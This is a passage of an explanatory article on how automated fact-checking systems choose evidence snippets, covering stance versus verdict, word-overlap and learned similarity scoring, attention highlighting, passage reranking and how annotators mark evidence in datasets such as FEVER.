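# Evidence snippets as explanations of automated fact-checking: how they are chosen, how people judge them, and where they mislead

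## What a fact-checking model predicts and what its snippets are meant to explain

Fact-checking means assessing whether a written or spoken statement is true. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* that a professional can take several hours or days to check a single claim. Automated fact-checking aims to do parts of this work with software. A typical system takes a claim (the statement to check), searches for documents about it and outputs a verdict, such as true, false or not enough evidence. Many systems also display evidence snippets, which are short passages copied from the documents and presented as the reason for the verdict. What these snippets can explain depends on what the model predicts and how it reaches that prediction.

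### One claim through the pipeline

In 2014 Britain's Sunday Mirror reported that the singer Robert Plant had turned down an $800 million offer from the businessman Richard Branson to reunite Led Zeppelin, and had ripped up the paperwork. Global News reported in *Robert Plant denies he turned down Led Zeppelin reunion offer* that Plant's spokesman called the report "fabricated", Branson denied making any offer, and the Mirror removed the article from its website. Suppose a system has to check the claim that Plant ripped up an $800 million contract to reunite the band.

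The system first retrieves documents, either from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or through a web search engine. Ordinary search engines rank pages by relevance, and *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from such tools, attributes poor retrieval to this ranking. A page can match a claim closely and still be of little help in judging it. For the Plant claim, a search might return the Mirror's story, a denial, a cautious retelling and an article about Branson's space company.

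The system then splits each document into paragraphs or sentences, gives each one a relevance score for how closely it matches the claim, and keeps the highest-scoring passages. Mohtarami, Baly and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Stance Detection Using End-to-End Memory Networks*, built a neural network with a memory component that does this with the first nine paragraphs of each document.

Stance is how a text relates to the claim. Mohtarami and colleagues use four labels and illustrate them with the Plant story. "Led Zeppelin's Robert Plant turned down £500m to reform supergroup" agrees with the claim. A sentence in which Plant's publicist calls the report rubbish disagrees with it. "Robert Plant reportedly tore up an $800 million Led Zeppelin reunion deal" discusses the claim without taking a side, because of the word "reportedly". A line about the launch of Branson's spacecraft is unrelated.

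Finally, the system combines the stances into a verdict and shows its snippets. In *Integrating Stance Detection and Fact Checking in a Unified Corpus*, Baly, Mohtarami and colleagues (2018) describe the combining step as adding up the strength of the stances, taking into account each source's reliability. Some systems instead go straight from the claim and passages to a verdict, and a large language model can produce the verdict and explanation in a single response.

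### Stance and verdict

The Plant story also shows why a stance label cannot stand in for a verdict. It appears in a dataset that Ferreira and Vlachos, in *Emergent*, took from a rumour-debunking project run by journalists. The journalists collected articles about each claim and marked each article as for the claim, against it, or merely observing it. Separately they judged the claim itself, which stayed "unverified" until they thought they had adequate evidence. For the Plant claim their record includes these three articles:

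| Source | Stance of the article | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | for | 39,140 |
| US News | against | 850 |
| Forbes | observing | 3,360 |

Their verdict was that the claim is false. The label "for" on the Mirror article is still correct, because the article asserts the claim. A stance label describes an article's position on the claim rather than whether the claim is true, so a model can get every stance right and still get the verdict wrong. A simple vote among the three articles ends in a tie, and weighting the votes by shares favors the false claim by a wide margin. To reach the right verdict, a system needs information beyond the stances, above all about which source to trust.

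The difference between stance and verdict also matters for snippets. The Mirror's headline is an excellent reason to predict that the document agrees with the claim, but a bad reason for the verdict "true", which is wrong here. A study that tests snippets as explanations of stance therefore does not show how well they would explain verdicts.

Augenstein (2021), in *Towards Explainable Fact Checking*, points out that a model predicts a claim's veracity with respect to certain documents and cannot detect when important counter-evidence is missing from them. Most systems also assume that the documents themselves are factual, which *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes as a standing assumption of the field. For this reason, Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". Das, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Human-centered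 NLP Technology for Fact-checking*, add that fact-checking is potentially recursive, because the evidence may need to be checked before anyone can rely on it.

### How a model turns text into a prediction

Models calculate with numbers, so words must be turned into numbers first. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, built so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. *Embeddings*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook on language processing, starts with counts of neighbouring words in Wikipedia. "Cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" 2 times, so its vector from these two counts is (442, 2). The vector for "strawberry" is (60, 0), and the vector for "digital" is (5, 1670).

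A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine of "cherry" and "strawberry" is almost exactly 1, the maximum, and that of "cherry" and "digital" is below 0.01. Working systems use vectors learned from large amounts of text. Mohtarami and colleagues use vectors with 100 numbers per word, learned from two billion tweets.

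Such vectors are poor at separating opposites, because words like "accept" and "reject" appear in much the same contexts. When Ferreira and Vlachos removed word vectors from their stance classifier, its accuracy on the test set rose by 0.19 percentage points. They partly attributed the vectors' failure to help to antonyms, which methods that rely solely on context cannot learn. For fact-checking, this means that high similarity between two texts is better evidence that they share a topic than that they agree.

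An encoder is the part of a model that turns a whole passage into a vector, or into one vector per word that reflects the surrounding text. Mohtarami and colleagues use both a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes words in order and carries information forward, and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. Most current language models use an encoder or a close relative, the transformer, which relies on attention.

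Attention is essentially a weighted sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". To build a vector for "it", the model compares "it" with the other words, gives each a weight, multiplies each word's vector by its weight and adds up the results. If "chicken" gets a large weight, the new vector for "it" draws heavily on "chicken". A fact-checking model can combine passages in the same way, weighting each by its score against the claim.

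The weights come from a function called softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the weight of item i is

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three passages into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −5, −6 and −7 produce the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter. A weight of 0.67 therefore means that a passage scored higher than the others in its set, but all of them may be poor. Models commonly use softmax again at the end to turn scores for the possible labels into probabilities.

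All these calculations depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Developers collect examples labeled with the right answer. The model outputs a probability for each label, and a training program changes the parameters slightly to make the right label more probable, repeating this many times. Mohtarami and colleagues used about 75,400 claim-document pairs from the Fake News Challenge, a stance-detection competition, each with one of the four stance labels.

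Those labels apply to whole documents and do not mark the paragraph that justifies the stance. The snippets are chosen using the network's similarity scores, which are trained to help predict the label and may not pick out what a person would call the evidence. Training can also reward shortcuts. Augenstein gives the example of a person's name that appears only in false claims in the training data. A model will very likely learn to predict "false" whenever that name appears. Even if the model also displayed a well-chosen passage, the passage would have had little to do with the prediction.

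### Snippets, highlights and written justifications

A snippet is one of several forms an explanation can take. In *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2024) give the example of the claim that the director of the film *Legend* is English. The evidence is two passages, one naming Brian Helgeland as the director and the other listing his only citizenship as American. These passages are extracted snippets if they are shown unchanged. A written justification is new text, such as a sentence saying that Helgeland, the director, is American and not English. Word highlighting marks individual words in the evidence without changing the text, such as "director" and "U.S.", often those with the largest attention weights.

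Extraction, broadly defined to include highlighting, was the usual method when Kotonya and Toni (2020) surveyed the field in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*. By 2024, Eldifrawi and colleagues found that written justifications dominated recent research because readers understand them most easily. Highlighting is particularly difficult because researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a prediction at all, as Kotonya and Toni show by citing two opposing papers from 2019.

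Some fact-checking systems write a justification first and derive the verdict from it, some produce both together, and some pass the verdict to a separate module that writes the justification. Eldifrawi and colleagues observe that the last design keeps the verdict and justification consistent. But a justification written to fit a verdict is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

Extraction is appealing because a reader can check a quotation against its source. If the words are there, the system did not make them up, whereas a written justification can contain a statement that appears in no document. But a genuine quotation can still be a poor explanation. For example, the Mirror did print its headline, although the story was false. Cutting a quotation can also reverse its meaning. The publicist's denial ends with the words "he rejected a £500m Led Zeppelin reunion", and a system that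 extracted only those words would present a denial as a confirmation.

Other failures come from what a quotation leaves out. Neither *Legend* passage settles the claim alone, since one omits the director's nationality and the other omits the film. Whether they settle it together depends on which *Legend* the claim is about, because Ridley Scott, who is English, directed a different film with that title in 1985. Guo and colleagues call showing the retrieved evidence "a rather weak baseline" for justification. It does not show how the system used the evidence, or what assumptions connect the evidence to the verdict.

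### A reason to believe and a report on the model

Developers use snippets both to give readers a reason to believe the verdict and to show what led the model to it. A snippet's quality depends on the claim, the source and the facts for the first use, and on what happened inside the model for the second. Mohtarami and colleagues have both uses in mind when they describe their snippets as supporting the model's prediction and helping human experts decide whether a claim is factual.

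A snippet can serve one of these two uses and fail at the other. Suppose a model labels the Plant claim true because of the Mirror's headline, and displays the headline. The snippet accurately shows what the model relied on, so an editor can spot the mistake at once, but it gives no good reason to believe the verdict. Now suppose a model labels the claim false because of a shortcut involving Plant's name, and displays the publicist's denial. The reader gets a good reason to accept a correct verdict but a wrong idea of how the model works, which could mislead them when the model checks the next claim about Plant. Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish good evidence, which helps produce a correct verdict, from a good justification, which accurately reflects the model's reasoning whether or not the verdict is correct.

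Whether a snippet is "good" can therefore mean several things, and researchers have measured at least six.

- Relevance: the snippet is about the same matter as the claim. The Forbes headline, "Robert Plant Reportedly Tears Up $800 Million Led Zeppelin Reunion Contract", is highly relevant.
- Stance: the snippet agrees or disagrees with the claim, which the Forbes headline does not.
- Adequacy: a person who reads the snippet accepts it as a good reason for the prediction. Much of the literature calls this plausibility.
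- Evidential sufficiency: the snippet contains enough information to settle the claim, whatever the model did with it. A headline that Plant turned down £500 million falls short, since it mentions no contract and no ripping up.
- Faithfulness: the model's prediction actually depended on the snippet.
- Usefulness: people who see the snippet judge the claim better than they would without it, a practical test for a field in which *Show Me the Work* finds significant gaps between the available tools and what fact-checkers need.

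## Relevance: scoring snippets by their similarity to the claim

Automated fact-checking systems choose snippets using relevance scores, which mostly measure how similar each passage is to the claim. Older methods count shared words, while newer ones compare vectors representing the claim and passage or run a neural network over both together.

### Word overlap

Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Truth Lies*, built a system that checks a claim against the first 30 Google results and shows short extracts as the reason for its verdict. The program cuts each article into every possible run of one to four consecutive sentences, so a ten-sentence article yields 34 of these windows. It then scores them in five steps:

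1. Compute the overlap, meaning the percentage of the claim's single words and adjacent word pairs that also occur in the window.
2. Discard windows with an overlap below 40%. If none remain, ignore the article.
3. Use a stance classifier to estimate the probability that the window supports the claim and the probability that it refutes it.
4. Multiply both probabilities by the overlap, and take the larger product as the window's score.
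5. Keep the five windows with the highest scores.

The system averages the stance probabilities of these windows and passes the averages to the classifier that judges the claim. It also draws the evidence it displays from these windows.

For example, the claim "Robert Plant ripped up an $800 million contract" has eight words and seven pairs of adjacent words, for a total of 15 items. The paper does not define the overlap percentage exactly, so the table below uses the share of these 15 items that occur in the window. The windows and their stance probabilities are invented.

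| Window | Overlap | Supports | Refutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Robert Plant ripped up an $800 million reunion contract." | 14/15 = 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| "The story that Robert Plant ripped up an $800 million deal is false." | 13/15 = 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| "Plant's publicist called the report rubbish." | 1/15 = 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.95 | discarded |

The explicit denial ranks first. The publicist's statement is also a denial, and from someone close to Plant, but it falls below the 40% threshold because it mentions "the report" instead of repeating the claim. A longer window that includes the sentence before it may pass the threshold if that sentence restates the rumour.

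The stance classifier in step 3 does not take the claim as input. It is a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a learned weight for each word or word pair in the window. Popat and colleagues trained it on articles from debunking websites such as Snopes and left out names so that it would not learn to associate particular celebrities with hoaxes. On labeled Snopes articles, it was right 76.69% of the time. The strongest signs of refutation include "hoax", "fake" and "not true". Overlap is therefore the only part of the score that depends on the claim. A window that repeats the claim and then calls some other story a hoax could rank very high.

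Plain overlap counts "an" as heavily as "Plant" and misses synonyms. TF.IDF is a common remedy for the first problem. It multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by the logarithm of how rare the word is across a collection. In a collection of 1,000 articles, a word that occurs in all of them gets a rarity factor of log₁₀(1000/1000) = 0, and a word that occurs in ten gets log₁₀(1000/10) = 2. Each text then becomes a list of these weights, and a program can compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their lists.

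Word vectors help somewhat with synonyms. *DeClarE* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2018) scored each 100-word snippet by multiplying the fraction of the claim's words it contained by the cosine between the average word vectors of the claim and the snippet, and kept those that scored at least 0.5. The vectors can lower the score of a snippet that shares words with the claim but not meaning. However, because a cosine cannot exceed 1, they cannot bring in a paraphrase that contains fewer than half of the claim's words.

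### The memory network's learned scores

The methods above use a similarity formula fixed in advance, whereas the memory network of Mohtarami and colleagues learns part of the formula from examples. The network takes the first nine paragraphs of a document, where nine is the median number per document. For each paragraph j, an LSTM produces a vector mⱼ, and a CNN with five-word filters produces another, cⱼ. A separate LSTM and CNN convert the claim into the vectors s_lstm and s_cnn.

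The network then computes three scores for each paragraph, and uses each of the first two to rescale a vector before going on:

1. It takes the cosine between the TF.IDF lists of claim and paragraph, and multiplies mⱼ by this number. The aim is to filter out unrelated paragraphs.
2. It computes an LSTM score from the rescaled mⱼ, equal to s_lstmᵀ M mⱼ, and multiplies cⱼ by it.
3. It computes a CNN score from the rescaled cⱼ, equal to s_cnnᵀ M′ cⱼ.

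M and M′ are matrices, or tables of numbers, which are learned along with the rest of the network. A score of this form, called bilinear, is calculated by multiplying each coordinate of the claim vector by each coordinate of the paragraph vector and by the matrix entry for that pair, then adding up the results. A dot product multiplies only the matching coordinates.

A small example shows how the two can disagree. Let the claim vector be (2, 1), and let two paragraphs have the vectors A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 3). The dot products are

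- A: 2×2 + 1×0 = 4
- B: 2×0 + 1×3 = 3

so A ranks higher. Now let M have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying the claim vector by M gives (2×1 + 1×0, 2×1 + 1×1) = (2, 3), and the bilinear scores are

- A: 2×2 + 3×0 = 4
- B: 2×0 + 3×3 = 9

so B ranks higher. The change comes from the 1 in the top right corner of M, which connects the claim's first coordinate to the paragraph's second. If training shows that a certain feature of claims tends to go with a different feature of informative paragraphs, the matrix can record that connection. With 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, M has no effect and the bilinear score equals the dot product.

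Because each step rescales the next vector, the scores multiply. Suppose a paragraph has a TF.IDF cosine of 0.5, and its LSTM and CNN scores would be 2 and 3 without rescaling. Its LSTM score becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1, and its CNN score becomes 1 × 3 = 3. If the cosine is 0 because the paragraph shares no words with the claim, both later scores are also 0, however well the paragraph paraphrases the claim. According to the published equations, then, this neural network still depends on literal word matches. Multiplying two negative factors also produces a positive score, so a high final score can't be taken as proof that both the LSTM and CNN vectors fit the claim.

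To predict the stance, the network gives a small classifier the average of the rescaled cⱼ vectors, the maximum and mean of each of the three scores, and the two claim vectors. The maximum indicates how well the best paragraph matches the claim, and the mean indicates how closely the whole document relates to it. A softmax turns the result into probabilities for the four stance labels.

The snippets come from the same calculation, but Mohtarami and colleagues give no explicit formula for this last step. They write in the published version that it uses the CNN scores and M′, and in the preprint they also list the LSTM scores. A plausible reconstruction starts from the CNN's filters, which together give every five-word stretch of text its own vector. Replacing cⱼ with that vector in the CNN score would give each stretch a score.

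In one published example, the claim is that a Justin Bieber ringtone saved a man from a bear. The highlighted text includes "the bear retreated back into", with a score of 0.39. This snippet stops mid-phrase because it is cut at exactly five words. When neighbouring stretches have similar scores, the system merges them into a longer snippet and reports their average score. The scores have no fixed scale for what counts as a good match. The best paragraph in the ringtone example scores 1.0, while the top snippets in an example about a giant crab score close to zero or below.

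### What the stance results measure

Mohtarami and colleagues tested the network on the Fake News Challenge data, which the organizers derived from the same rumour-debunking project as the Plant record. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) describes how the dataset was built. It started with 300 topics, each with 5 to 20 news articles, and each article had a headline that summarised its stance. Every article was paired with every headline on its topic to produce the related pairs, and articles were paired at random with headlines from other topics to produce the unrelated ones. The "claim" in this dataset is therefore one of these headlines.

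Of the 75,385 pairs, 72.8% are labeled unrelated, 17.7% discuss, 7.4% agree and 2.0% disagree. The organizers reserved 200 topics for training and 100 for testing. The training part has 49,972 pairs, according to the Fake News Challenge data page, and the percentages there work out to 840 pairs labeled disagree.

With classes this uneven, accuracy is a poor measure: a program that always answers "unrelated" is right 72% of the time. Macro-F1 is more informative. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of the program's answers for that class that are correct) with recall (the share of the class that the program finds). Macro-F1 averages the four results, so the rare "disagree" class counts as much as "unrelated". Mohtarami and colleagues report these test results, in percent:

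| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "unrelated" | 20.96 | 72.20 |
| LSTM alone | 37.23 | 60.21 |
| Gradient boosting | 46.13 | 86.32 |
| Memory network with dot product | 50.21 | 83.85 |
| Memory network with learned matrices | 56.75 | 87.27 |

The challenge's official baseline uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, with hand-made features such as word overlap and a list of refuting words. The memory network scores more than ten points higher in macro-F1 without such features. Its macro-F1 is close to the 57.79 of the winning system, which combined several models.

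Replacing the learned matrices with a dot product lowers stance-prediction performance by 6.5 points, which is the paper's evidence that learned similarity helps. But the dot-product version first passes the claim through a trained layer, and a layer of that kind also multiplies the claim by a learned matrix, so the two versions may be more alike than their names suggest. They also differ in size, with about 275,000 and 378,000 trainable parameters, and the paper gives a single result for each. The experiment therefore does not isolate why the version with learned matrices did better.

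Topic matching also earns unusually high scores on this dataset. Telling random pairs from related ones is easy, and the best systems reach an F1 of about 0.99 on the "unrelated" class. Hanselowski and colleagues calculated that a program that separated the two perfectly and answered "discuss" for every related pair would score 0.833 on the challenge's official measure, higher than the winning system's 0.820.

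On "disagree", the best of the top three systems reached an F1 of 0.151, compared with 0.667 for the combined answers of five human raters. These systems' errors also suggest that they relied on word matching. They tended to label unrelated pairs as related when the texts shared words, and related pairs as unrelated when the texts used synonyms. Humans also struggled with the finer distinctions. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.686 over all pairs but 0.218 without the unrelated pairs.

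None of these figures measures the quality of the snippets, since the labels do not mark any passages as evidence. If an article's seventh paragraph calls a story a hoax, the network might label the article "disagree" because of that paragraph's effect on the averaged vector. The test would count this as a success even if the network's top snippet were a stray phrase from the opening.

The equations easily allow such a mismatch. The CNN scores rank the paragraphs for display, but they reach the classifier only as a maximum and a mean, which do not identify the highest-scoring paragraph. Mohtarami and colleagues suggest that the network did well because it captured good snippets. That may be true, but stance accuracy cannot confirm it, and they checked the snippets separately by hand on 100 examples.

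HyperAI's list of benchmark results, *Fake News Detection On Fnc 1*, includes a 2021 system by Sepúlveda-Torres and others that scored 90.73 on the official measure, compared with 81.23 for the best version of the memory network. The newer system is better at stance detection, but its score is no better a guide to how well it extracts evidence.

### Attention weights and sentence scores

DeClarE, the 2018 model by Popat and colleagues, scores the individual words of an article rather than its paragraphs. It averages the claim's word vectors, joins the average to the vector of each article word, and converts each pair into a number between −1 and 1 using learned weights and a tanh function. A softmax turns these numbers into attention weights. A bidirectional LSTM encodes the article's words, and the model averages the encoded vectors using the attention weights. It combines the result with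 vectors for the claim's speaker and the article's publisher to predict how credible the claim is, then averages the predictions over all the articles found for the claim.

DeClarE shades the words with the largest weights. Because tanh ranges only from −1 to 1, the largest weight can be at most e² (about 7.4) times the smallest. In a 100-word snippet, where the average weight is 1%, no word can exceed about 7%. A dark highlight therefore marks a word that counted more than its neighbours, but much of the total weight remains on unhighlighted text.

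The highlighted words also do not have to resemble the claim. Training adjusts the weights to predict the verdict, so any word that helps can receive a high weight. In one of the paper's examples, the politician Barbara Boxer claims that an opponent's plan would mean slashing Social Security. Popat and colleagues point to the highlighted words "barely true" and "sketchy evidence" in a New York Times passage. These words help predict the verdict, but the passage reports someone else's fact-check. The researchers had excluded pages from the PolitiFact website, the source of the claim and its label, but a newspaper can repeat a fact-checker's judgement.

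Adding attention raised macro-F1 from 0.78 to 0.79 on claims from Snopes and left it at 0.66 on claims from PolitiFact. The 2017 system with hand-made features still did better on Snopes, at 0.82. Whether attention weights explain a prediction is a question of faithfulness.

Many later models kept the approach and applied attention to sentences as well as words. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evidence-aware Fake News Detection with Graph Neural Networks* that these methods score each word independently and are poor at connecting facts that are far apart. In their example, a checker needs two facts from an article that names the Trump administration in one place and mentions the opening of a prison holding 5,000 Taliban much later. Their model turns the text into a network that has one point for each distinct word and links words that occur close together. Both passages contain "Taliban",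 so the network connects them through that word. The model then scores how redundant each word is, taking its neighbours into account, and removes the most redundant ones.

Sentences are easier to read than shaded words. FAKTA, an online fact-checker by Nadeem, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *FAKTA*, highlights whole sentences in each document. It uses relevance to rank documents and stance to mark sentences. After an initial search, it counts the nouns, adjectives and numbers in the claim, in the document's title, and in both, and computes

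(matches / claim words) × (matches / title words) × initial search score.

If a claim has five such words, a title has four, and three match, the factor is 3/5 × 3/4 = 0.45. This simple formula improved retrieval on FEVER, a dataset of claims written from Wikipedia sentences, with gold evidence. In one search setting, it raised the share of relevant documents retrieved at the top rank from 40.7% to 62.4%.

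Within each document, FAKTA computes a stance score for every sentence and colors the relevant ones by whether they agree with, disagree with or discuss the claim. Readers can also sort these sentences by stance, for instance to see the strongest disagreement first. Sorting by stance differs from ranking by similarity, because a sentence can repeat the claim almost word for word and still have a low "disagree" score. Nadeem and colleagues measured how well FAKTA finds documents and predicts verdicts, but they did not test the highlighted sentences. Verdict accuracy was 59% when the only options were supported and refuted.

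### Ranking passages in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems usually rank passages in two stages. A fast search finds a few dozen candidates, and a slower model reorders them. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, used a typical version to search 20.8 million Wikipedia passages. Their first stage uses both BM25, a word-matching formula related to TF.IDF that also corrects for passage length, and dense retrieval. In dense retrieval, an encoder turns the claim and each passage into vectors, here of 768 numbers, and the program ranks passages by the cosine between their vectors and the claim's. Since the passage vectors do not depend on the claim, a developer can compute them once and store them.

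Pavlíček and colleagues then merge the two rankings by giving a passage 1/(60 + r) points from each list in which it appears, where r is its rank counted from zero. A passage that comes first in one list and is missing from the other gets 1/60, or about 0.017. A passage that comes tenth in both gets 2/69, or about 0.029, so it ranks higher.

Other systems add the scores themselves. *TRUST Agents* (2026) uses 0.6 times the BM25 score plus 0.4 times the dense score. *VeriFin* (2026), a system for financial claims, adds to the cosine a bonus for exact label matches in the rows of a company's tables. Weights like 0.6 and 0.4 are hard to interpret because a cosine cannot exceed 1 and a BM25 score has no fixed maximum. Unless the developer first puts both on a common scale, the actual split can be very different from 60:40. Using ranks avoids this problem but discards how much higher the first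 passage scored than the second.

In the second stage, Pavlíček and colleagues pass the 40 best candidates to a cross-encoder, a model that processes the claim and a passage together and outputs one score. It can account for how words in the two texts relate, which a cosine between separately computed vectors cannot do directly. But it has to run once for every claim-passage pair, so using it on 20.8 million passages for each claim would be impractical. At most eight passages then go to the language model that gives the verdict.

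Reranking helps, but retrieval still misses many supporting passages. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims in peer reviews, compares four ways of finding the supporting passages in a scientific manuscript. BM25 alone did worst. Dense retrieval followed by a cross-encoder did best, but its recall among the top ten passages was only 0.53. When a language model received the correct passages instead, its score rose from 0.904 to 0.988.

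*Peerify* uses the same small cross-encoder as Pavlíček and colleagues. The model is named after MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages labeled for relevance. A high score therefore means roughly that the passage looks like a good result for a web search on the claim, whether or not it supports the claim.

Dense retrievers don't always meet even this modest standard. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents that differed in a controlled way and compared how retrievers scored them over 250 questions. The retrievers gave higher scores to short documents, information near the beginning, repeated names and exact word matches.

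In one test, the question is who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One document repeats the title three times and adds that reviews were mixed. The other states that Ubisoft published the game, but in the middle of text about a Nigerian town. The retrievers scored the document without the answer higher. When several such biases were combined, even the best models selected the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. These were artificial documents designed to expose weaknesses, so ordinary error rates should be lower. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) tests whether rewriting the query reduces these biases.

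A preference for exact matches could be especially problematic in fact-checking because a claim, unlike a question, already contains an answer. If a claim names the wrong publisher, the similarity score favors a passage that repeats the error over one that gives the right name, even though the two may be equally relevant in the everyday sense.

One response is to score support instead of similarity. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which looks for exaggeration in scientific papers, fine-tunes language models to judge whether a document provides supporting evidence for a claim. Its training data include about 184,000 supporting items and 246,000 non-supporting ones. A support score is closer to what a reader wants from a snippet, but a passage that refutes the claim also fails to support it, so refutations and irrelevant remarks can both score low.

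*Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) uses language models to rerank scientific papers, with a prompt to exclude similar but potentially conflicting sources. This suits the system's task of finding the paper a claim comes from. In a fact-checker, the same instruction could remove the best counter-evidence.

All these methods can score passages one at a time, but many claims need several passages together. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this with the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it requires three facts: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The third fact shares only one content word with the claim, "France", so a similarity ranking may well put it below a dozen passages about Acme.

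*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 1,000 claims with gold evidence. The score depends on how many sentences a reader must read, starting from the top of the ranking, to get a complete set of evidence. It is 1 if the reader reads no more than the minimum, 1/2 with one extra sentence, 1/3 with two, and so on. The table gives averages for all claims and for claims grouped by the number of sentences they need.

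| Ranking method | All claims | One sentence | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of sentence vectors | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Inference model | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned reranker | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, choosing one sentence at a time | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Cosine similarity works fairly well when one sentence is enough and badly when the evidence is spread over three or more. The inference model, trained to decide whether one text implies or contradicts another, does even worse. Alt and colleagues suspect that it classifies a sentence with only part of the evidence as neutral. For example, "Alder is a city in France" does not, on its own, support or refute the claim about Acme's founder.

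GPT-4o did better when it chose each sentence in light of those already selected (0.75) than when it ranked all of them at once (0.69), partly because the top passages in a similarity ranking are often paraphrases of one another. *TRUST Agents* reduces this repetition by lowering the score of passages that resemble those it has already chosen. In a test on half the claims, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, reached 0.88, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Both models are old, so current ones may well do better. Their advantage over similarity scoring comes from judging what a passage adds to the others, since a similarity score compares only one passage with the claim.

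Similarity scores are also a poor sign of whether a collection holds any evidence at all. When Pavlíček and colleagues moved their system from small collections of pre-selected evidence to the full collections, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset. On the Wikipedia claims, the loss was among those whose correct label was "not enough information". This is probably because a search through millions of passages always returns eight top results, and for most claims some of them will be about the right people and events. These passages can score highly even though none of them settles the claim.

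## Stance: finding snippets that take a side

A passage can closely match a claim whether it repeats, disputes or merely mentions it. Denials are a particular problem for similarity ranking because they usually restate the claim, as the publicist's denial did in the Plant story.

### The giant crab and the bear

Mohtarami and colleagues printed two examples of their memory network's snippets, with scores. In the first, the claim is that someone photographed a 50-foot crustacean, "Crabzilla", lurking in the water at Whitstable in England. The article disagrees, and the network predicted this correctly. Counting five words back from each printed score, with punctuation marks as words, gives these snippets:

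| Snippet | Score | What the phrase does in the article |
|---|---|---|
| "that a giant crab is" | 0.0033 | restates the claim |
| "a well-doctored hoax" | 0.0012 | rejects the claim |
| "conceivable that someone is playing" | 0.0007 | begins a suggestion that someone altered the photo |
| "biologist has killed off claims" | −0.0008 | rejects the claim |

The first and last snippets come from the same sentence, in which a marine biologist dismisses the story. The network gave its highest score to the half that states the rumour and its lowest to the half that dismisses it. Someone who saw only the top snippet would probably think the article backs the story. This order is reasonable as a ranking by relevance, since the claim is about a giant crab, not biologists.

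In the second example, the article agrees with the claim about the bear and the Justin Bieber ringtone. Mohtarami and colleagues report a score of 1.00 for a snippet that, by the same count, reads "song baby . rightly startled". This snippet joins the end of a sentence naming the song "Baby" to the start of the next, and mentions neither the bear nor the man. A longer snippet, from a sentence that states the whole claim, scores only 0.41.

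The network does better on some other articles, where its snippets include "proved a hoax" and "shot down a CNN report". So it can find words that take a side, but a high score doesn't indicate that it has.

### Do low scores signal disagreement?

According to the published paper by Mohtarami and colleagues, the very small or negative scores in the crab example help the model make accurate predictions. The preprint describes the same scores but notes only that the prediction was correct. Neither version includes a test of whether the low scores helped.

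The network's classifier could learn from the maximum and mean of the paragraph scores that a document tends to disagree with the claim if it shares many words with it but has low learned scores. The classifier would need the word overlap, or some other input, to tell such documents from unrelated ones, which presumably score low too.

If the network does work this way, its snippets explain "disagree" predictions poorly. The predictions would depend on the general level of the scores, which a reader cannot see in the words "that a giant crab is". The system would also display the wrong snippets. It shows those with the highest scores, but if low scores indicate disagreement, the best evidence is at the bottom of the list, where "killed off claims" is. One example can't establish whether the network works this way. A first check would be to compare the typical scores of agreeing and disagreeing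 articles.

### How annotators mark evidence

Developers can train a model on passages that people have labeled as supporting or refuting a claim, rather than relying on similarity scores to find evidence. Three datasets from 2018 and 2019 contain such labels, collected in different ways.

The largest is FEVER, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Annotators wrote short claims based on Wikipedia sentences, then altered them by paraphrasing, negating, replacing part of the claim with something similar or dissimilar, or making the claim more general or more specific. This produced 185,445 claims. In a separate step, annotators who did not know the original sentence labeled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information". For supported and refuted claims, they also selected the sentences that justified the label. They could choose from the introductions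 of the main subject's page and the pages linked from it, and could add other pages.

Under the guidelines, annotators had to ask whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe the claim, or stronger reason to believe it was false. They were also told to be cautious. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because she could hold both citizenships, but a sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship would refute it.

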